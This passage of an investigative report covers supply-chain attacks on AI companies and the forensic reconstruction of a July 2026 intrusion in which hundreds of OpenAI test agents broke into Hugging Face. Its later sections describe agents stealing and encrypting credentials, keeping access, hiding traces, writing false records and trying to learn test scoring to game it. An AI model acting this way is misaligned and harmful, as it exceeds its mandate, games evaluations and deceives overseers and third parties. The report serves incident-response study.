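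One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to those experts dated 25 June, says the malicious code let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. The intruder downloaded personal information. Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but the dates it gives mean the access could have lasted most of a week. The letter also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which is what Trivy is.

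The size of the theft is uncertain. The Record reported that another criminal group, Lapsus$, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and that Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about this. It is unclear how Lapsus$ would have got data from an attack that investigators tie to TeamPCP. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), lists AI training information among the exposed data and reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor. Mercor's letter covers only the experts' personal information and describes entry into Mercor's systems, not those of its clients.

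### Forty minutes or two and a half hours?

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were online for "about 40 minutes". PyPI says it quarantined them 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload, blocking further downloads. NHS England (2026), which oversees England's health service, says in an alert that the quarantine happened at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload.

PyPI's figure is probably the right one, since PyPI imposed the quarantine. It received the first report of a problem 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when the 40 minutes LiteLLM gave would already have passed. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the hostile versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be nearly 3,000 a minute, compared with a normal rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM combined.

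LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice to users than in its estimate. It told them to check their systems if they had installed the package before 16:00 without specifying a version. The malicious versions had been deleted by that time.

The number of victims is harder to establish, since the same computer could account for many of the 119,000 downloads. In August, the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), another AI-generated summary, put the number of affected organisations at over 2,500. An organisation can count as "affected" just because it installed the package, whereas at Mercor an intruder also used the company's credentials.

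### How the TanStack attackers published without a password

TanStack is a collection of free packages for building web interfaces. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 of them without stealing anyone's password or long-lived token.

GitHub lets anyone propose a change to a public project. TanStack's build system automatically built some of these proposals before a maintainer had looked at them, to measure how they affected the size of the software. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attacker opened a proposal at 10:49 UTC. When the build system ran the proposal's code, the code left malicious files in a cache, which stores files for later builds to reuse. At 11:31 the attacker removed all the changes from the proposal and closed it.

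Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted someone else's unrelated change, which started the release process. That process reused the cached files, and the hostile code among them took the short-lived token that let the build system publish to npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26, the attacker published 84 hostile versions, two for each package.

TanStack had tried to separate strangers' code from its own by giving it read-only permissions, but those permissions did not cover the cache, so nothing checked what passed through the cache from strangers' code to TanStack's. A researcher had already described this kind of cache attack in 2024.

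An outside researcher reported the hostile versions at about 19:50. TanStack had no alert of its own, and considers itself lucky that the hostile code broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to notice. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the versions itself, because npm's rules don't allow this when other packages depend on them. It had to ask npm's staff to remove the files, and people could still install them in the meantime.

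The hostile code was also a worm, meaning it spread by itself. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), it looked for other packages the victim maintained, then published hostile versions of those too.

### What the attack did to OpenAI and Mistral

Two OpenAI employees' computers installed malicious versions of TanStack npm packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the intruder reached some of the internal code repositories the two employees had access to and took "limited credential material" from them. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used those credentials, or that the intruder had reached customer data or production systems.

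The repositories also contained signing certificates, which prove to a computer that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief could use one to make a malicious program look like ChatGPT. OpenAI found no such program, but it replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps.

OpenAI had done much the same weeks earlier. On 31 March, its process for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran a hostile version of Axios, a JavaScript package. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers had hijacked a maintainer's npm account, and that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not obtain the signing certificate, partly because of when the hostile code ran. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and set an update deadline of 8 May, three days before the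 TanStack attack.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI began configuring its computers to refuse newly published packages. The two employees' computers did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

At Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, the worm reached a developer's computer. Malicious versions of Mistral's own packages, which customers use to connect their programs to its models, then appeared on npm and PyPI. The GitHub Advisory Database records that the npm versions were available from 22:45 on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning. They did no harm because their code looked for a file under the wrong name. But according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the Python version collected credentials from Linux computers as soon as a program loaded it, and stayed online for about three hours.

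Mistral said in its advisory that there was "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". But TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral also confirmed that a code management system was compromised. Both statements can be true only if "infrastructure" does not include that system. Mistral said that the affected data was not part of its core code, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe.

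TeamPCP advertised 450 of Mistral's repositories, about five gigabytes, for up to $25,000. TeamPCP had reason to make the collection sound valuable, and Mistral had reason to play down the damage. The low price is weak evidence that the code was less important than advertised. Mistral has confirmed that someone entered its systems, but not how much they took.

### Data held by a supplier

Attackers can reach an AI company's data by breaching one of its suppliers. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics service, to study how people used its website for developers. *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data* (Apostol, 2025) reports that attackers got into Mixpanel through text-message phishing and copied a set of customer data.

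Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November 2025 but gave OpenAI the affected data only on 25 November, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* (2025) reports. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but not passwords, keys, payment details or chats.

OpenAI announced the breach the next day and at first described the affected people as users of its API, the service that lets programs use its models. Early reports therefore said that ChatGPT users were unaffected. On 19 December OpenAI corrected its announcement, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), to add a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer website. It said it had notified these users at the same time as the others.

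### A model used without permission

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected companies because of the model's hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source.

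Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to a model through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web (2026), the company had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the group involved got access partly because one member worked as a contractor.

Using a model this way gives people its answers but not its weights, so unauthorised use would be a fairly minor matter for most products. It was more serious with Mythos Preview because Anthropic had restricted the model to control who could use its hacking capabilities.

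According to the security company Halborn (2026), the stolen Mercor data revealed how Anthropic names its tools, and the group used this information to reach the model. If so, the compromise of a free security scanner in March led, through LiteLLM and Mercor, to the use of a restricted model in April. But the connection is unconfirmed, because Anthropic's statement mentions only an unnamed vendor and the press accounts stress the contractor's role.

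### How headlines merge these cases

The table separates what the intruders entered from the damage that companies have confirmed or journalists have reported.

| Case | What the intruders entered | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | A supplier of OpenAI | Theft of OpenAI customers' contact details |
| Mercor, March 2026 | A supplier of several AI companies | Theft of experts' personal information |
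| Axios package, March 2026 | OpenAI's process for signing Mac apps | No confirmed theft |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A vendor's environment | Reported use of the model without permission |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Two OpenAI employees' computers and some code repositories | Theft of some credentials |
| TanStack, May 2026 | A Mistral developer's computer and a system for managing code | Hostile versions of Mistral's packages, and an unknown amount of code |

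Headlines often name the best-known company instead of the one the intruder entered. *OpenAI Breach Alert* (Constantinescu, 2025) states that the intrusion took place entirely within Mixpanel's systems, but someone who saw only the first words of the headline would think OpenAI's own systems were breached. Nolan's (2026) headline, which begins "Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic", correctly names Mercor as the breached company but mentions the two famous clients before the word "breach".

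The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), whose text is AI-generated, makes a different mistake by stating as fact the seller's claim that TeamPCP stole 450 repositories.

Articles may also merge several attacks into one. Notebookcheck (2026) covered the TanStack cases together with an intrusion into GitHub's internal repositories and correctly observed that both involved developer tools, but the tools were different. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026) traces the GitHub intrusion to a malicious code editor extension. A company that removed every malicious TanStack version would still have been exposed to the extension.

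Companies' statements can mislead by making an incident seem less serious than it was. OpenAI's announcement about TanStack opens with what the attackers did not reach, and mentions the two computers and the code repositories only further down. In the Mixpanel case, "Our systems were not breached" was accurate, but customers' names and addresses could still help someone write them a convincing phishing message.

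### Fixed versions and delayed updates

A company can pin a package, which means specifying the exact version to install. LiteLLM's official ready-made software image pinned its packages, and people who used that image were unaffected. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM itself would probably have avoided being compromised if it had pinned Trivy.

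A version number or label may not be enough, because on some services a maintainer or intruder can move a label to different code. OpenAI said one cause of the Axios incident was that its signing process relied on a movable label. It is safer to record a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents, and refuse any file that does not match.

Companies still have to update eventually, but they can reduce the risk by waiting a few days after each release. PyPI gives three days as an example, which would have been long enough to keep out the hostile versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Axios. The LiteLLM versions were available for about two and a half hours, the Telnyx versions for 3 hours and 42 minutes, and the Axios versions for "only a few hours", according to SecurityWeek.

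These cases may make delays look more effective than they are, because the cases became known after someone quickly noticed the hostile code. A delay does not protect against code that nobody notices for a month. Delays also depend on somebody examining new versions early. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company was the first to report LiteLLM to PyPI, which received 13 reports in all. If everyone waited three days, security researchers who scan new packages would have to do most of the checking, as they did with TanStack.

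A delay can also hold back urgent fixes. Attackers exploited some flaws in Artifactory within four days of publication, so a company that waited three days to install every fix would have had almost no time left. PyPI recommends handling security updates separately, and two widely used update tools exempt them from the delay by default.

### Signatures and short-lived credentials

Many packages now carry a signed record of the project and build process that produced them. Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) points out that the hostile TanStack versions had valid signatures and passed verification. The attacker had published them through TanStack's own release process, so the records were accurate but did not show that the code was safe.

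Signatures would have been more useful against the LiteLLM attackers, who uploaded their versions from outside the normal process. If LiteLLM had signed its earlier releases, the missing signature could have warned anyone who checked. LiteLLM has since begun signing its software images.

PyPI also recommends short-lived publishing credentials, which have a similar limit. LiteLLM's credentials were long-lived, and it has been replacing them. TanStack already used short-lived ones, but the hostile code took a token during the release process and used it immediately. TanStack noted afterwards that nobody had to approve individual releases, a step PyPI advises projects to require. Approval works best if the build system cannot obtain a token until someone has approved the release, because the hostile code at TanStack published while the tests were still running.

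Build systems can also run their steps separately. LiteLLM is moving its tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments, so that a compromised scanner would have no access to publishing credentials. TanStack's experience suggests checking what the steps still share, including caches.

### Limits on suppliers and contractors

There is less evidence about defences against a compromised supplier or a careless contractor, because public accounts of the Mercor and Mythos Preview incidents give few technical details. The clearest example is the Mixpanel breach, in which the intruders could not take OpenAI customers' passwords or payment details because the stolen dataset did not contain them. A company can limit what an attacker could steal from any supplier in the same way, by sending the supplier only the data its work requires.

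A company can give each contractor a separate account, restrict it to certain tasks and close it when the work ends. These measures might not have stopped the Mythos Preview group, because a contractor with access to a model can let other people use it. Anthropic would have had to notice that the account's activity did not match the contractor's job. The vendor may have been better able to see this, because the environment was its own.

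## How investigators reconstruct an intrusion

Investigators usually start work after an intruder has got in, so they have to reconstruct events from whatever records survive. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this work into four phases. Investigators collect the data by copying it and protecting the copies from change, examine it to extract the relevant parts, analyse those parts to answer questions about the incident, and report the results. Where the evidence fits more than one explanation, NIST advises them to report the alternatives too.

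Collecting evidence can conflict with stopping the intruder. OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on 5 July and says it preserved the storage. The next day it switched to a new, empty server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report by METR and Redwood Research, says OpenAI told the investigators that the switch erased the messages agents had left on the old server. The investigators saw only one agent's transcript from before the switch, and no messages from the ten days leading up to it. Those messages may still exist in the storage OpenAI says it preserved.

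### What different records can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's logs | What the victim's systems received or ran, and when | Who was responsible, and anything the systems did not log |
| The intruder's own logs | What the intruder tried, including failed attempts | Whether the log is complete and genuine |
| Third parties' records | Which accounts and machines the intruder passed through | What happened inside the victim's systems |
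| Staged files (files the intruder stored for later use) | What the intruder had prepared or obtained | Who took the files, and whether anyone used them |
| Credentials seen in use | That someone had a working copy | Whether that person was the owner, the intruder or somebody else |

Investigators need more than one kind of record to support most conclusions. Hugging Face, for example, recovered logs from the Modal container that the agents had used to launch the intrusion, then matched them with logs from its own dataset workers and public interface. The container logs contained the agents' commands, and Hugging Face's logs could confirm which commands had affected its servers.

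Investigators can also use records to show that something did not happen, but only if the records would have captured it. noze reports that Hugging Face used network flow logs, which record how much data moves between machines, to rule out bulk copying of an internal database. OpenAI makes the weaker claim that it "found no evidence" of any other test run using a software image that agents had planted in its package server. How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly OpenAI logs such downloads.

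Investigators may also know a file's name without knowing what is in it. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* excerpts a version of Hugging Face's timeline in which the agents accessed test solutions stored in five datasets. Schneier quotes a more cautious version, which says only that the datasets' "names and files suggest a connection" to the tests. This wording also tells readers what the conclusion is based on.

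### Clocks and gaps

Two logs may give different times for the same event because a clock was wrong, one system used local time, or one log recorded the start of the event and the other its end. Investigators therefore use events that appear in both logs to line up the rest.

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines of the July intrusion disagree in places. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands with the highest level of permission in the Modal container from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events puts this more than seven hours later. The companies also differ by about an hour on when the agents used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to Hugging Face's clusters on the night of 11 July. A single wrong clock cannot explain both differences, because it would have shifted both times by the same amount. Many agents were attacking the same systems,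 so each company may have recorded a different agent's success, or OpenAI may have missed the earliest one.

Gaps in the record are harder to notice than conflicts. OpenAI's test machines occasionally reset to an earlier state, which removed recent activity from the agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they lost 3–4% of the activity of the agents they studied this way. In one case, an agent found messages that it had sent but didn't remember. The messages survived because they were on a different system from the transcript, and without them nobody would have known that anything was missing.

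### The first alert at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security data. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company said that several signals, taken together, had revealed the intrusion. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, however, the security tools produced signals but nobody put them together during the attack.

Hatagale's reading in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* fits Hugging Face's own statement better. In this reading, the system combined the signals into a coherent warning but did not rate it as serious enough to call the staff on duty. That would also explain why Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. The agents got into the first worker early on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off their access on the Monday. Both noze and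 Hatagale were summarising Hugging Face's timeline, so neither account is independent evidence.

### What the 17,613 recovered actions cover

Hugging Face's reconstruction covers the period from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The company grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging nearly three actions each. noze gives the daily totals.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
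|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |
| Total | 17,613 | |

About 28% of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production servers, and most of the rest failed or achieved nothing, so the total is not a count of attacks on the company. Hatagale counts only 56 actions, about 0.3%, that copied data out.

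The more than 17,000 events that Hugging Face analysed are not a count of everything the agents did. On 16 July the company described its source as the "full attacker action log", but in the same passage it mentioned "tens of thousands" of automated actions. Its later timeline says that it retrieved "some of the agent logs" from the launchpad. The log was probably "full" only in the sense that Hugging Face analysed everything it had.

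Agents also used other routes, which the launchpad would not have recorded. On the evening of 12 July, for example, an agent downloaded a private file from Hugging Face using OpenAI's package server as a relay. Hugging Face's logs might contain the download, but not the agent's commands. The true number of actions is therefore higher than 17,613, and nobody has published a good estimate of it.

Incomplete logs can distort the daily pattern as well as the total, since a day may look busy only because more of its records survived. The peak on 11 July is probably real, because Wijk and colleagues worked from separate records at OpenAI and found that the agents' messages to one another peaked on the same day.

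Their records also help explain why the activity then fell. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all those that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs, but do not know what. To Hugging Face, it might have looked as though the intruder had found what it wanted or was trying to avoid notice.

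### Decoding the logs with GLM-5.2

The agents had split up and encrypted much of the data they moved, so the stolen credentials were in the logs in unreadable form. An ordinary text search found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered, according to noze. Investigators found the rest after working out the encryption key, which Hatagale says the agents had left scattered through their own logs. If Hugging Face had relied on the text search to decide which credentials to replace, it could have left three-quarters of them working.

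Doing all this by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face turned to language models. It first tried commercial models hosted by their providers. According to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The work involved sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. A filter that checks only the text can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker, because an investigator trying to understand attack code may send the same code as an attacker trying to improve it.

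Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download and run. Fortune (2026) reports that the Beijing company Z.ai had released it only in mid-June. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company. With the model's help, Hugging Face finished the work in hours. The company says this work would usually take days.

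Providers can lift their filters for people they trust. Wijk and colleagues hit the same kind of filter when using GPT-5.6 Sol to study the intrusion, and OpenAI gave them a version without it. They called this version "crucial" to their work, but they had arranged their access with OpenAI in advance. Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion by an unknown attacker, and even a willing provider would have needed time to check who was asking. The provider would also have received Hugging Face's stolen credentials along with the logs.

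Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. It did not argue that providers should remove their filters. A company could also arrange access to an unfiltered commercial model in advance, but it would still have to decide whether to send its secrets to the provider.

### How OpenAI found the connection

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether any of its own data was affected.

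Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests from its package server's accounts to an identity service. OpenAI says nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face. Its investigators found that agents had used a file stored with Organization 1, the outside storage service, and traced the file to the agents' account there.

OpenAI preserved the account's contents, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could disable the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference, describes this reply as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same.

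Hugging Face then reported two more matches. During its investigation, it had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same account at Organization 1.

### How strong was the evidence?

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an intrusion, and it usually depends on matches like these. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much each match should change an investigator's mind. In its simplest form:

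odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. All the numbers below are invented to show the method.

Suppose OpenAI's staff initially gave the hypothesis a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If it was true, there might be an 80% chance that Hugging Face had already replaced the two credentials. If it was false, the chance might be 4%, since Hugging Face could have replaced them for some other reason. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. The hostname of an internal OpenAI server is much less likely to turn up by coincidence, so its ratio might be 500, and the ratio for the storage account might be 100.

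| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Replaced credentials | 20 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Matching hostname | 500 | 10,000 to 99 | 99% |
| Matching account | 100 | 1,000,000 to 99 | 99.99% |

With these numbers, the credentials alone would justify a phone call but not a public announcement. The strength of this evidence depends on why Hugging Face had replaced them. In its statement of 16 July, the company said it had begun replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. If it had already replaced half of all its credentials at random, there would be about a one-in-four chance that any two had both been replaced, and the likelihood ratio would be only about 3. OpenAI says that Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking these particular credentials, which makes the match much stronger evidence.

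The starting probability matters too. Hugging Face had publicly described an autonomous system that seemed to be built on a security research tool and that worked through many short-lived sandboxes. That same week, OpenAI had been running many AI agents on hacking tests in sandboxes. Someone who noticed the resemblance might have started at 10%, and the credentials would then have raised the probability to 69%.

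The last row of the table is the least reliable, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the matches are independent, and they may not be. The agents found the login for the storage account in a public archive, so a stranger could have found it too. That stranger could then have read the agents' files, taken the Hugging Face credentials and attacked Hugging Face from the same account. The files also included material about OpenAI's package server, so its hostname could have turned up as well. In that case, one unlikely event would explain all three matches.

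An investigator should therefore estimate a single ratio for the three matches together. If the matches were 1,000 times as likely under the hypothesis as under all the alternatives combined, the probability of the hypothesis would rise from 1% to 91%, not 99.99%. That would be strong evidence, but it would still leave roughly one chance in eleven of accusing the wrong party. More matches from the same account would hardly help, because the stranger's involvement would explain those too.

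OpenAI could look for a different kind of evidence in its records of its agents' actions, and the matches of 20 July were important mainly because they showed where to look. In one transcript, an agent uploads a hostile dataset to Hugging Face and recognises the name of one of the company's workers in the data that comes back. Wijk and colleagues date this to about 04:40 on 11 July, within minutes of the time in OpenAI's table. A stranger's use of the agents' files could not explain this transcript.

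### How METR and Redwood Research read the transcripts

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over six days, on terms that let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Their two main sources were a copy of the improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. They pieced together the board's 1.2 million entries into more than 70,000 messages and files.

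At first the investigators had a much smaller set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

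OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and found a likely author for six more. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. With one message in 100 unattributed, the true share could be as low as about 95%, so the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim. Agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would also not appear in the sample.

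The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times. They started from moments when an agent saw the current time, for instance in a reply from a website, and spaced the other actions evenly in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test used stretches where known times were fairly close together, so errors elsewhere are probably larger.

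Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's attempt to get a malicious change into Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive.

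GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk, but not the risk of ordinary errors.

The transcripts mainly revealed things that Hugging Face could not easily see from outside, such as how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as a single agent because its investigators were looking at commands that came largely from one launchpad. The transcripts showed about 1,200 agents using the message board, including the roughly 700 that took part in the attack. Some of the 700 only helped, for example by searching the web for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so fewer than that got into the company's servers. About 95% of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model and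 the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts also suggested a different motive. Hugging Face had inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the solutions to its test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. Many of the agents already thought their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would not have helped. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of motive than a list of the files they opened. But the investigators read it mostly in extracts chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol, which they found tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

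### Records that an intruder can change

Wijk and colleagues found that some of the records the agents had written were false. Investigators should therefore give more weight to records the intruder could not reach, and should copy the others before the intruder can alter them. Agents had gained administrator control of the machines that ran the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages. They thought large changes to the copied messages were unlikely but could not rule them out. A company can reduce this risk by sending log entries, as they are written, to a separate system that lets the original machine add entries but not change them.

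Records can mislead investigators by accident. In an article for the security-training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the intrusion, describes logs cluttered with the agents' musings and with code from the hacking test. Some of that code looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff could not tell the test code from real rootkits. Rebuilding was a sensible way to make the machines safe, since it worked whether or not the rootkits were real. But it also destroys any evidence that nobody has copied, so a company that needs to know what happened has to save the old disks first.

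The intruder also controlled the launchpad logs until Hugging Face retrieved them. An investigator can be fairly confident in an entry that matches one in Hugging Face's own logs. The 3,779 actions of 9 July are harder to check, because the agents had not yet reached Hugging Face's servers and the company had few records of its own to compare. OpenAI has the agents' transcripts from that day. Comparing them with the launchpad logs might also explain why the two companies disagree about when the agents took over the container.

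## Why the first accounts of the July 2026 intrusion disagreed

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and wrote that it had started with a malicious dataset. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had used stolen credentials and zero-days. OpenAI did not mention a malicious dataset, and the only stolen credentials in Hugging Face's statement were ones the intruder collected after getting in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* compared the two statements and called Hugging Face's version "a materially different attack path".

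Other companies needed to know which account to act on. A company that read only OpenAI's statement might have started by replacing leaked passwords and tokens, while one that read only Hugging Face's might have started with the software that opens datasets.

### Did one of the companies have to be wrong?

Someone who thinks the two statements contradict each other could argue as follows:

1. Both companies were describing the same intrusion.
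2. Each company named the first step of that intrusion.
3. The steps they named were different.
4. An intrusion has only one first step.
5. Therefore, at least one company was wrong.

OpenAI and Hugging Face covered different parts of the intrusion. OpenAI's account began in its own test environment, and Hugging Face's began at its own production servers. The companies were certainly describing the same intrusion, because they had matched credentials, a hostname and a storage account by 20 July. OpenAI's statement the next day referred to Hugging Face's and quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. Delangue would probably not have thanked OpenAI if he thought it was contradicting his company, although he may not have seen the full statement.

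Only Hugging Face named a first step. It wrote that the intrusion "started" in its data-processing pipeline, and it called the flaws there the paths "used for initial access". OpenAI began its sentence about credentials and zero-days with "In one example" and said the attack included them, without giving an order. The Record omitted both qualifications when it summarised OpenAI's version as a breach using stolen credentials and "a second zero-day vulnerability". OpenAI had also written "zero-day vulnerabilities" in the plural, which could cover both flaws that Hugging Face described.

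The malicious datasets and the zero-days were also part of the same step. The agents used the datasets to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's dataset workers. These flaws were zero-days because Hugging Face had not known about them. The only real difference between the two statements is therefore the credentials.

The date of initial access depends on which system is meant. The agents got into a Modal customer's application on 9 July, used Hugging Face users' tokens on 10 July and reached Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July. Hugging Face has used "initial access" for two of these events. In its statement of 16 July, it meant the dataset, but its animated replay puts "Initial access" on 9 July, when the agents had reached only the Modal container from which they would later attack Hugging Face. Someone who watched the replay without reading the accompanying text could date the entry into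 Hugging Face two days too early.

The argument fails because Hugging Face did not rule out the use of credentials and OpenAI did not rule out a dataset. The Record's description was still fair at the time, because neither company's statement explained how the credentials and the dataset were connected.

### Did the agents upload the dataset with an exposed token?

OpenAI's August report says that an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens with write access on 10 July, and that an agent uploaded the first dataset that exploited an unknown flaw on 11 July. The report does not identify the account or token used for the upload, so it does not show whether the agent used one of those 14. It says that agents used exposed credentials "together with vulnerabilities" to expand their access between 10 and 13 July, but this summarizes all four days and does not specifically describe the upload.

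The conclusion is probably correct. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that found the tokens also developed the dataset attack about 19 hours later. Agents were also having trouble getting their own accounts. Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Swarm traces found that agents tried to build software to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to stop automated programs from signing up.

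However, agents kept trying to open accounts after they had the tokens. If one of them succeeded, the uploader could have used the new account instead. Agents in an unrelated test had found six other tokens in May.

OpenAI's first statement may have referred to the production credentials that agents took from a Hugging Face worker on the morning of 11 July, since the word "stolen" fits them better than it fits these tokens. If so, the dataset came first, the stolen credentials second and code execution third, which is compatible with Hugging Face's version.

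The missing detail makes little difference to how Hugging Face should protect its servers. Anyone with an ordinary account could have uploaded the same file, so revoking the 14 tokens on 10 July might have delayed the agents but would not have fixed the flaw. The detail matters more to the tokens' owners, who might want to know whether an agent used their account to attack the platform.

### How the accounts changed

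Both companies published their first statements before they had finished investigating. Several longer accounts followed.

| Date | Publication | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's disclosure | An AI attacker, a malicious dataset |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | OpenAI's responsibility, stolen credentials, zero-days |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's technical timeline | The launchpad and the two ways into the dataset workers |
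| 28 July | OpenAI's update | The name of the package proxy, and four accounts on other services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face's edit to its timeline | A statement that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised |
| 5 August | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat | How OpenAI connected the two incidents |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | The 14 tokens and a detailed table of events |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research's report | The number of agents and their reasoning |
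| 25 September | Swarm traces' investigation | Evidence that the agents had left in public |

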